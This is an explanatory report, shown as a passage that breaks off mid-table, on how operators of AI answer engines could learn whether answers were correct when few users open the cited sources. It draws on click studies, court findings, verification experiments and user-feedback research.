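# Learning Whether AI Answers Were Correct When Users Do Not Check the Sources

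## What search engines learned from clicks and what answer engines see instead

An answer engine replies to a question with a written answer, which it usually composes from web pages and shows with links to some of them. Examples are Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT when it searches the web, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that have appeared above many of its search results since 2024. The text comes from a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of writing to predict which words come next. Such a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page for users, warns that the overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to click the links and check important information in more than one place.

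That advice leaves the checking to the user, and browsing data from the Pew Research Center suggest that few users open the links. If nobody checks a wrong answer, the operator (the company that runs the engine) usually receives no complaints. For conventional search engines, users' clicks were a partial substitute for complaints.

### How clicks trained the ranking

Suppose someone wants to know how late the town library stays open on Sundays. A conventional search engine finds matching pages in its index, orders them with a ranking model, and shows about ten links, each with a title and a short extract. The user skips the first link and opens the second, which lists opening hours from three years ago. After five seconds the user goes back, opens the fourth link, and stays there. The engine's log now records the order of the links, which ones the user opened or skipped, and the time spent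 on each page before coming back (the dwell time). When thousands of people do the same, engineers can retrain the ranking model so that the fourth page moves up and the second moves down. Better results attract more users, whose clicks can be used to retrain the model again. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop a data flywheel.

Clicks and dwell time are implicit feedback, which means the operator infers a judgement from what users do while looking for something, such as opening hours. Explicit feedback is a judgement that users give on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a written complaint. Implicit feedback takes no extra effort from users, so operators can collect huge amounts of it, but they have to work out what it means.

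The fullest official account of the loop comes from the American antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. In its September 2025 ruling on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described a Google dataset called Glue as "essentially a 'super query log'". For each query, Glue records the text, the language, the user's location and type of device, everything that appeared on the results page, and the user's clicks, hovers and time on that page. Navboost, an important part of Glue, adds up queries and clicks on web results. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of user data, about as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in 17 years. The court considered this such a large advantage that it ordered Google to share the data behind Glue with qualified competitors.

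Even Google did not rely on clicks alone. RankEmbed, another ranking model in the ruling, learned from search logs and human raters' scores for results. Google evidently thought human judgements were worth paying for, although it already had clicks from all its search users.

### What a click measured

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) gave one reason for caution about clicks. In the study, students at Cornell University answered ten questions with Google while a device tracked their eye movements. Separate judges then ranked the same results by how promising each one looked. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often.

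Students favored the top result even when the judges preferred the second. In those cases, students who clicked just one of the top two chose the first 5 times out of 7, compared with 19 times out of 20 when the judges preferred the first. The numbers are small, but the preference for the top link persisted when the researchers secretly swapped the two results. They called this trust bias, meaning that people click a link partly because the search engine has put it first. They also found a quality bias. When they reversed the whole list, students clicked links that were less relevant on average. A click therefore shows only that a link looked better than the others the user had noticed, and the top link has an advantage in that comparison.

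Joachims and colleagues avoided this problem by reading clicks as comparisons. If a user opens the first, third and fifth links, the third probably looked better than the second, and the fifth better than the second and fourth, because people mostly read down the list and will have seen the links they skipped. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 89.5% agreement between two judges and 50% for guessing. When the judges rated the full pages instead of the extracts, the inferred preferences matched theirs 78.2% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time.

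Those figures are good for free data, but they measure relevance. The judges ordered results by how likely they seemed to lead to useful information, and nobody compared the clicks with the pages' accuracy. One of the ten questions was who discovered the first modern antibiotic. A page that named the wrong scientist could have looked as promising in the list as a correct one, and a student who believed it would have had no reason to go back and click another result.

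The library search has the same weakness. The user left the old page because its date was visible. Without a date, the user might well have accepted the wrong closing time, and the log would have recorded the visitor as satisfied. Clicks helped show whether a page was correct only when readers could recognise an error and left because of it.

Search engines could not rely on clicks to detect errors, because clicks were plentiful but weak evidence of whether a page was correct. Answer engines remove both that evidence and the reading that used to follow a click. Someone who opened a page could see who had published it and when, and could compare it with the next result. That reading protected the user even when the operator learned nothing from it.

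### How an answer engine composes its reply

In an answer engine, software does most of that reading for the user. Dai and colleagues divide the process into stages, and an error can occur at any of them.

The engine first splits the question into smaller searches. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners and gives the example question of how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might generate searches for the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. If it splits the question badly, every later stage works on the wrong material.

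Next, the engine runs the searches and collects material from the results, often passages instead of whole pages. This material supplements the language model, whose knowledge stops at the date of its training data and which may otherwise fill gaps with made-up information ("hallucinations"). Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The engine does not always use the best results available. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google grounds its Gemini models with FastSearch, a tool that is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but that returns lower-quality results.

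The model then writes the answer from the retrieved text. Apple's Eddy Cue told the court that the model "now reads all of those 10 links", work the user once did. A Microsoft witness said that these products treat search results as fact, so the quality of the results affects the quality of the answers. If the library's old page ranks highly, the reply can repeat the closing time listed there.

Finally, the engine attaches links, which may not lead to the pages the model used. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company's models identify more supporting pages while generating a response. A link can therefore lead to a page the system found to accompany a statement, and opening it may tell the user little about where the statement came from.

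### What silence can mean

Now the library user asks an answer engine, reads "The library is open until 8 pm on Sundays", and closes the window. The operator can record the question, the searches, the retrieved passages, the answer and the links. But it may see only that the user spent a few seconds on the page and opened none of the links.

This silence can follow either a correct answer that gave the user everything they needed or a wrong answer that the user believed. A user who was given the wrong opening hours for a library may not discover the mistake until they find the door locked, long after the session ended, and then has little reason to go back and report it. Or the user may have spotted the error at once and left to phone a neighbour who works there. Time on the page does little to separate these cases, since a plausible wrong answer takes about as long to read as a right one.

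Searches without clicks predate answer engines. In the 2005 experiment, students who saw Google's normal ranking made an average of 0.80 clicks per query, which means that at least one query in five led to no click. When Joachims and colleagues reversed the results, the average fell to 0.64, so a missing click was some evidence of worse results. An answer engine aims to make clicking unnecessary, so a missing click can also mean that it succeeded.

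The old loop has not stopped entirely. Google's answers draw on rankings that clicks helped to train, and people still click on ordinary results. But the court noted some evidence that features such as AI Overviews reduce those clicks, which would leave less fresh data for the rankings. It also found little evidence that Google trains its Gemini models on users' behaviour in search. Google does use "Search data" to train the model that shapes the text of AI Overviews, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data that was or how much it mattered.

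Explicit feedback fills only part of the gap. Dai and colleagues point out that a thumbs-down applies to the whole answer and does not identify which stage failed, so they propose letting users correct individual stages. In the library case, the operator would receive the same thumbs-down whether the engine had searched for the wrong branch, retrieved the old page, or misread the new one.

### Correctness, support and satisfaction

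A thumbs-down also doesn't show what the user disliked. An answer is correct if what it says is true. It is supported, which some studies call grounded, if the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. Satisfaction is whether the user was content with the reply, which depends on what the user wanted and believed as well as on the answer.

Suppose that the library now closes at 5 pm on Sundays. A recent notice on its website gives the new time, while the old page still gives 8 pm. Three users ask the same question and get different replies:

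| Answer | Linked page | Correct? | Supported? | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open until 8 pm | Old page | No | Yes | Leaves, satisfied |
| Open until 5 pm | Old page | Yes | No | Leaves, satisfied |
| Open until 5 pm | Recent notice | Yes | Yes | Wanted to work late; gives a thumbs-down |

The only answer that draws a complaint is the one with nothing wrong with it. An operator who checked only the citations would accept the false answer in the first row and reject the true answer in the second.

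Satisfaction is also the easiest of the three for an operator to report. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results, and that searches in the United States had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the feature launched. Search volume and satisfaction are reasonable measures of whether people like a product, and the first user in the table would count in the product's favour on both.

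Real answers, too, can be correct without being fully supported by their sources. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test in which Oumi, a company that builds AI models for checking claims, put difficult factual questions to Google and analysed 1,609 of the resulting overviews. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and had every claim supported by the cited sources. In the overviews with wrong answers, roughly half of the individual claims were still supported.

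The 39% figure needs some care because Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but judged support on every claim in the overview, which is a stricter test. It also compared the claims only with the specific passages Google linked to, and Webb acknowledges that the model may have drawn on other text. Google objected that the questions were unlike those its users ask and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

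Those complaints matter less when comparing two versions of the product, because Oumi used the same questions and methods for both. On 158 questions, the share of correct overviews rose from 89% to 94% when Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

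## Measuring how often users check an answer

The library user who read "open until 8 pm" could have caught the mistake by opening the link and seeing that the page was three years old, or by phoning the library. Both are verification, which means anything a user does to test an answer, inside or outside the product. Only the first is a click-through, which means opening a link shown with the results or the answer.

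People also click because they want to read more, or to buy the kettle the answer recommended. A click-through rate can therefore overstate checking as well as understate it. It is still the most common measure, because clicks are easy to record. Researchers have used five methods to study what people do after reading an answer:

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing panel | Pages that volunteers visit after a search in daily life | Why they opened a page, and anything they did offline |
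| Field experiment | How behaviour changes when researchers alter the results page | The same, plus people who drop out |
| Laboratory task | Steps taken on questions with known answers | What people do when nobody has set them a task |
| Conversation log | What users type to a chatbot | Everything outside the chat |
| Survey | What people say they do | What they actually do |

### How often people open the links

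The best-known evidence that very few users check sources is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025. An app recorded every web address that 900 American adults visited on a tracked device in March of that year. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 12,593 of which produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

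The 1% is partly a reconstruction. Pew knew which addresses people had visited but not what Google had shown them, so in April it used a scraping service to run every search again and save the first page of results. If someone's next address matched one of the first three links in the summary, Pew counted a click on the summary. This method misses some clicks, because the summary may have changed since March and because a fourth or fifth link did not count. It also counts some clicks on ordinary results, because Pew credited the summary whenever a link appeared in both places. But even if the true figure were 3%, users would not open a cited source in 97 of 100 visits.

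According to PPC Land, a trade news site, Google called Pew's research "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and said it still sends billions of clicks to websites every day. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* also describes the total number of clicks as relatively stable from year to year. The 900 volunteers in Pew's research accept tracking and may not search like everyone else. But more than 80% of the searches in Pew's data had no AI summary, so the total number of clicks could hold steady even if almost nobody opened the sources of AI answers.

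A more serious weakness of the comparison between 8% and 15% is that pages with and without summaries attract different users from the start. Google produced a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website and will click on it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which sorts panel members' next steps into the same categories, uses a statistical model to account for the type of query and each person's habits. It still makes no causal claim, because the summaries were not randomly assigned.

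### Experiments that remove the AI answer

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned whether people saw AI Overviews. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a Chrome extension and agreed to keep it for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other links up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

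Google generated an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews the extension had deleted. With the overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% without it. On the remaining searches, where there was no overview to delete, the two groups behaved alike. Agarwal and Sen later reported a 39.8% reduction in clicks in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, slightly more than the 38% in their April draft.

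The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of all overviews. Those further down made no difference to clicks. Agarwal and Sen warn that Google may place overviews differently for different kinds of question, so position itself may not be the cause.

They counted clicks from anywhere on the page, so their figures give only an upper limit on how often people opened a cited source. If 72% of searches with an overview led to no outside click, at most 28% included a click that could have been made to check the overview, and many of those clicks must have been for ordinary reading.

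Pew's figures put the limit much lower, at about 9%. But the two studies differ by a similar factor on searches without an overview. Users clicked a result in 15% of those visits in Pew's panel and in about half of those searches in the experiment. The gap therefore probably comes from the methods and the participants. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks directly and accepted only people who often used the web on a desktop computer. With an overview, the click rate was lower by almost the same proportion in both studies, around 40%.

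Other estimates vary just as widely. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis in which as many as 68% of all American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. For searches with AI Overviews, AdExchanger reports that the marketing-software company Semrush put the rate at 38% in October 2025, down from more than 45% that January. A comparison within one study that uses a single method is more informative than any of these absolute rates.

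Google's AI Mode goes further than the overviews by replacing the usual results page with a conversation. *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals* (Lazuk, 2026) describes a field experiment by Wang, Gleason and colleagues with 1,100 participants. Giving people only AI Mode lowered click-through to outside websites by 18.8 percentage points, while removing Google's AI features raised it by 8.8 points. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reported similar findings in September from a study of over 1,000 users. Both reports probably describe the same experiment, so they should not count as separate evidence. Agarwal and Sen also tried AI Mode on a third group, but they treat those results as exploratory because so many participants left or installed other extensions to escape it.

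In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who had only AI Mode clicked through to sources less often, even though they trusted the information they found on Google less. Their use of competing search engines rose by 11.2 points, so some may have checked answers there, but others may have switched because they disliked AI Mode.

The few clicks that remain may also have a different purpose. Citation Labs, a marketing firm, ran a usability study in which people drew up shortlists. In AI Mode, 64% of participants clicked nothing. Those who left for another website mainly wanted to verify a candidate they had already accepted, whereas people using ordinary search clicked to discover and compare options. If this holds more widely, clicks from an AI answer are more likely than clicks from a list of links to be checks, but they come after the user has mostly decided.

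### What people say, and what they do when asked to judge

Surveys give much higher figures. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a nationally representative British survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for a study by the AOP, a publishers' association. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode.

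The publishers' survey recorded what users said they would do, and its results fit the behavioural data badly. AI Mode users said they were the most willing to click, but clicks fell sharply when Wang and colleagues made people use AI Mode. Publishers have a commercial interest in showing that users don't click, so any bias in their survey would probably understate users' willingness to click.

The survey is more useful for learning who stops at the answer. About a third of people felt no need to click when they completely trusted the source, and about a third when they completely distrusted it. An operator who sees no click cannot tell these groups apart. Around a quarter of people who used AI Mode about once a month finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves concludes that habit causes people to stop there, but people who are content to stop there may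 also become daily users.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026) come closer to measuring checking directly in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. Without mentioning the references, they asked 12 undergraduates to use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, and to judge whether the answers were accurate. They recorded clicks and also hovers, where the user rests the cursor on a link and often sees a short preview.

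Even students whose task was to judge accuracy mostly did not hover over or click the references. Both rates were below 25% for every system and highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems whose references the researchers had rated poor. Twelve students are too few for a reliable rate, and some may have judged the answers from what they already knew. But an operator who counts only clicks will miss people who hover to read the preview and don't click.

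### People who always check and people who never do

Unlike these studies, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) followed users across the web after they saw an answer that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Every participant saw three correct answers and three incorrect ones, chosen at random. The answers contained working links, and participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button marked "Web Search", or go anywhere else online. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

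The questions were hard because they had common wrong answers. One asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but many web pages name Asian elephants, from a more famous 2006 study. When the chatbot was wrong, it also named the elephants.

Most participants behaved the same way on all six questions. 82 people opened pages other than AI tools every time, and 63 never did. Only 54 did so for some questions and not others. When asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have meant checks with other AI tools, but many people seem to think they are more selective than they are.

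Whether an answer was correct had no detectable effect on how likely people were to open non-AI pages. The estimated effect was close to zero, and chance alone would produce one at least that large 92% of the time. Correctness also did not predict whether people visited another AI tool or sent the chatbot a message. Most people checked either always or never, so these results depend largely on the 54 who varied, and the study could have missed a modest effect. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to open other pages, and people were somewhat more likely to open them when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot.

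The 82 is not a reliable estimate of how many people check in daily life. Participants earned £12.50 an hour plus a £0.10 accuracy reward per question, so they had time to check and a small incentive to do so. The search button also reminded them that they could. Most people who started the survey quit when they learned about the browser extension, and those who stayed may be unusual. The researchers also removed anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, which is sensible quality control but excludes some of the people least likely to check.

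### What a check can tell the operator

Only about 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened came from links in the chatbot's answers. Based on the averages that Yazan and colleagues give, participants opened roughly 2,000 such pages, about 20 of them through the chatbot's links. Across 1,194 answers, that is fewer than two clicks per hundred answers, close to Pew's 1%. An operator looking only at clicks on its citations would have concluded that almost nobody checked, even though 136 of the 199 participants had opened at least one outside page.

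A click-through rate of 1% doesn't prove that people accept 99% of answers unchecked. Outside the laboratory, too, most users have another place to check. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate from the web-traffic company Similarweb that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. The article gives no figure for how many use it to check ChatGPT's answers. If they do, OpenAI can't directly see the search, and Google may see it without knowing which answer prompted it. A company that runs both a chatbot and a search engine could connect some of these searches to the answers that prompted them, but it would still miss offline checks, such as a phone call to a library.

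The operator also learns little from the checks it can see. A check is evidence of an error only if users check wrong answers more often than right ones. On any one question in the experiment, about 55% of participants opened a non-AI page. Suppose an engine gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong, and users check 55% of both the right and the wrong answers. They will check 5.5 wrong answers and 49.5 right ones. Wrong answers then make up 10% of the checked answers, the same share as among all answers, so the operator has learned nothing. If users instead checked 66% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones, the share of wrong answers among those checked would rise only to about 12%.

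A log of checks is therefore mostly a record of which users are cautious. An operator that sent only checked answers to its reviewers would mostly be sampling cautious users' questions, and might miss whole subjects that trusting users ask about.

Users who check an answer may still miss the error. In a study by Yazan and colleagues, when the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened more non-AI pages were no more likely to choose the right answer. The researchers suggest that people started from the chatbot's answer and stopped once they found one source that agreed with it. But the researchers had deliberately given the chatbot the most common misleading answer from search results, so a quick search could easily confirm the mistake. An answer that the AI had made up would probably be easier to expose.

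People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right. But people were no more accurate on questions where they opened more AI pages than they usually did, so those who use several AI tools may just be better at this task.

### Checks inside a conversation

The operator can see some checks because users type them into the chat, for example by asking for a source or objecting that a date looks wrong. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for such behaviour in its AI Fluency Index. It used a Claude model to mark 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for the presence or absence of 11 behaviours, including checking facts and questioning the model's reasoning.

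In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations more often specified their goal and the format they wanted at the outset, but they were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. One explanation Anthropic offers is that users see less need to check work that looks finished.

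Anthropic also gives reasons to doubt that explanation. The index measures only checking that appears in the chat, but users may also run the code, show the draft to a colleague, or silently compare a claim with what they already know. Some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app, may also depend less on facts.

Anthropic included only conversations with several exchanges, which leaves out anyone who asked one question, read the reply and left. This choice matters even more for an answer engine, whose operator knows least about those users. Within the sample, users who built on earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who did not, so including one-question visits would probably have lowered the rate of visible checking.

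### How citations change trust

Few people open citations, but the citations may still have an effect. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested this with a live question-answering system. Participants received chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant to the answer and others were random. The researchers recorded whether participants checked the citations and asked how much they trusted each answer.

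People trusted answers more when the answers included citations, even random ones. A random citation can support an answer only by luck, so the extra trust must have come from the appearance of a source. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) likewise reports that references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results.

Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. This has at least two possible explanations. They may have opened a random citation, seen that it had nothing to do with the question, and trusted the answer less as a result. Or they may have checked because they were already suspicious, which would fit Yazan and colleagues' finding that people with less trust in chatbots open more outside pages. The researchers controlled which citations participants saw but let them decide whether to check, so lower trust could be a cause of checking as well as a result.

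This makes user trust a poor way for an operator to test a new citation feature. If an engine adds five links to every answer and trust scores rise, links to unrelated pages might have raised them just as much. The links could even reduce checking if users feel reassured and see less need to look further. None of these experiments tested that directly, and the trust that predicted checking in *The Decision to Verify* was a general attitude to chatbots, which a few links may not change. An operator could test it by showing citations to only some users, provided it also tracked the pages that consenting users opened elsewhere.

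## Reading errors from what users do and say next

A user may notice a wrong answer without opening a citation, then press the thumbs-down, type "that's not right", ask again in different words, or leave. The operator can log all of these actions and search them for errors that nobody set out to report, but users also do the same things after correct answers.

In the library example, the library closes at 5 pm, but the AI tells one user 8 pm and another 5 pm. The table shows how each answer could lead to the same log entry.

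| Signal | After the wrong answer | After the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The user knows the real closing time | The user hoped to stay later, or disliked a long reply |
| Thumbs-up | The user believed it | The user found it useful |
| Correction | The user has seen the new notice | The user remembers the old hours |
| Complaint | The user found the door locked | The user also wanted the phone number |
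| Repeated question | The user doubts the answer | The user has forgotten it, or the page froze |
| Rephrased question | The user hopes for a better answer | The user now wants Saturday's hours |
| Quick skip | The user saw the mistake in the first line | The first line was all the user needed |
| Copying | The user pastes it into an invitation, or into another chatbot to check it | The same |
| Sharing | The user is mocking the mistake | A friend is coming along |
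| Leaving | The user believed it, or went to check elsewhere | The user had what they came for |
| Returning later | The user never found out | The user trusts the product |

Users very often leave without sending a second message, which gives the operator very little evidence of whether the reply was correct. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the conversations in each of two large public chatbot datasets, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, consisted of one question and one reply. Some of those users may have checked the reply after leaving. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a Google survey of 1,503 Americans, found that many respondents reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources.

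### Thumbs and tone in Google's Cider Chat

When users do stay, their next message may show what they thought of the last reply. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested this idea on Cider Chat, an AI assistant for Google's own programmers. They sampled 372 programmers who had each made more than ten requests during nine weeks in spring 2025. The programmers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations, but clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only about 200 replies. These ratings covered 0.6% of turns and about 2% of conversations.

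The researchers had a language model rate the tone of each follow-up message on a five-point scale, from extremely negative to extremely positive. At first it often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they added a step to separate the programmer's own words from the pasted text. The method only works on conversations with at least two messages from the user, about 67% of the total.

The method could score 67% of conversations, but most of the scores were neutral. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. Together, that 8% is still more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The scores were also fairly accurate measures of tone. When two researchers labelled a sample by hand, the model agreed with them on 75% of messages overall and 85% of the negative ones.

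This method suits programmers unusually well because they often see at once whether code works. If it fails, they are still in the conversation and have a reason to say so, whereas the library user doesn't find out until Sunday. Tone would therefore probably reveal fewer errors in an answer engine that handles everyday factual questions. Even for programmers, Nam and colleagues warn that tone reflects how users perceive a reply. Users can be frustrated by a correct reply they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

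The Cider Chat logs also show that the operator can learn little from whether people come back. Programmers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four (the correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People also stop using a tool because a project ends, and a user who never discovers an error won't leave because of it.

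Conversation length is a little more promising. Negative conversations in Cider Chat lasted about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) found that satisfaction in troubleshooting chats fell as conversations became longer and more repetitive. But people also continue conversations that are going well. In the conversations Jin and colleagues collected, 57% of users' messages extended or deepened an earlier task, and only 2.9% tried the same task again.

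### Repeats, rephrasings and quick skips

Complaints are also rare outside Google. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted six signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese AI assistant. Several of the researchers work for the technology company Tencent.

| Signal | Number found | How the software detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 10,337 | Wording very close to the previous question |
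| Rephrase | 4,773 | Wording close to the previous question |
| Skim | 756 | A very fast next message |
| Complain | 199 | Set phrases that express dissatisfaction |
| Dismiss | 187 | Set phrases that express dissatisfaction |
| Dislike | 65 | The dislike button |

A language model then checked the cases these rules picked out. One session can contain several repeats, so the first row does not mean a quarter of sessions went badly. Still, there were more than 200 repeats and rephrasings for every dislike, and an operator with little feedback will be tempted to count them all as complaints.

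The rule for skims shows how much guesswork such counts can involve. It flags a reply if the user's next message arrives within 0.15 seconds per character of the reply, up to a maximum of 30 seconds. The limit is 15 seconds for a 100-character reply and 30 seconds for any reply over 200 characters.

Hong and colleagues set these limits by studying skims that came just before a dislike. That shows how fast annoyed users move on, but not how many satisfied users move on just as fast. A satisfied user who reads "5 pm" in the first line and asks about parking ten seconds later would trigger the rule.

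Rephrasing is just as ambiguous. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who searched for "Conference poster layout", had the AI overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The person seems to have adopted the layout the overview recommended, but a simple rule would conclude from the second search that the overview had failed. When asked what was wrong with the overview, the person chose "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" unticked.

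The same researchers point out that AI overviews also make dwell time harder to interpret. Spending more than 30 seconds on a page used to count as a sign that the search had gone well. Now it may mean that the overview left out something the user had to find on the page, or that the overview made the user curious to read more.

Researchers who sort follow-up messages by hand run into similar problems. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative feedback into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying that the reply is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for missing information. They labelled 109 conversations and found such feedback in more than half of the later messages. But one of their examples, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", asks for an improvement without implying that anything in the plot was false. Praise can also be misleading,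 since they found that some users praised a model for going along with improper requests.

Software is worse than people at finding this feedback. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that Liu and colleagues had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. The newer GPT-5.1 also struggled in *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026), which used labels from the users themselves. For example, it mistook an ordinary change of subject for dissatisfaction.

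Saito and colleagues had more success when they compared each message with the same user's previous one. One person asked for an Instagram profile for an Apple Watch shop and then typed only "SHORTER". The change in style was a clue that the user was unhappy, but the complaint was about length, and every fact in the profile may have been correct.

### Dissatisfaction and falsehood

An operator might want to use a stronger language model to read a whole conversation and identify which answers failed. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on 2,000 replies, half with positive feedback and half with negative. The models received the conversation up to each reply and had to predict which kind of feedback the user gave.

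All 26 models leaned towards predicting that users were satisfied. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 75.3% of the time overall, but it identified only 61.5% of the replies that had disappointed users. DeepSeek V3 identified just 11.6% of them, because it predicted satisfaction almost every time. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. The task is also hard for people. Three customer-service professionals who each judged 50 cases scored between 66% and 74%.

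The researchers then trained a model of their own on about 17,000 examples of real feedback. It recognised 72.4% of the disappointing replies, so the skill can be learned. But what it learned was to predict users' reactions, and the labels contain no separate check of whether the replies were true. When the researchers sorted the 1,000 negative cases by cause, with a language model doing the first pass and people verifying the result, factual errors were a small part:

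| Main cause of the negative feedback | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Too long or repetitive | 34.3% |
| Task left incomplete | 24.8% |
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 11.5% |
| Factual error | 11.0% |
| Doubts about the reliability of the information | 10.1% |
| All other causes, including tone | 8.3% |

A model that matched these labels perfectly would mostly detect long or incomplete replies. It could also miss every false reply that users liked, because those carry a positive label. The 11% covers only errors in replies that disappointed someone, so it doesn't show how often the assistant was wrong.

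Wang, Shi and colleagues found a similar gap between satisfaction and support. A commercial search engine collected 6,589 user ratings through a short questionnaire under its AI overviews. The researchers compared the ratings in the test set with automated scores for whether each overview stuck to its source documents. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.08, so users were about as happy with poorly supported overviews as with well supported ones. Ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.23 to 0.32, with scores for whether the overview addressed the question. Some of the difference may come from mistakes by the automated graders, but users who don't open the sources also have little basis for judging whether an overview is faithful to them.

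Behaviour helped to predict satisfaction ratings. A simple rule based on clicks and rephrased searches reached a correlation of 0.18 with the ratings, and a model trained to interpret each action in context reached 0.46. But the ratings do not show whether the overviews are true.

Some dissatisfaction also depends on the person. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, note that the same reply can satisfy one user and disappoint another. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards says it should be vegan. They had a language model review each piece of negative feedback, and it judged that only 47.9% would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with most of the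 model's judgments.

### The complaint equation

Suppose that an operator has filtered out the remarks about length and tone and kept only complaints that an answer is false. It would be natural to assume that the topics with the most complaints have the most errors. Four quantities decide whether that is so:

- *e* is the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong.
- *n* is the notice rate, the share of wrong answers that users recognise as wrong.
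- *r* is the report rate, the share of noticed errors that users tell the system about.
- *f* is the rate of mistaken complaints, the share of correct answers that users report as wrong.

A wrong answer produces a complaint only if the user notices the error and then reports it, so these complaints make up a share *e·n·r* of all answers. The correct answers are a share 1 − *e*, and a fraction *f* of them draw complaints too. Adding the two gives:

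complaint rate = *e·n·r* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Take two topics with invented but plausible numbers. In both, users report 10% of the errors they notice and wrongly complain about 0.1% of correct answers. For football scores, 5% of answers are wrong and users notice 40% of the errors, because many of them watched the match. For drug interactions, 10% of answers are wrong and users notice only 5% of the errors. For every 10,000 answers on each topic, this gives:

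| | Football scores | Drug interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 1,000 |
| Errors that users notice | 200 | 50 |
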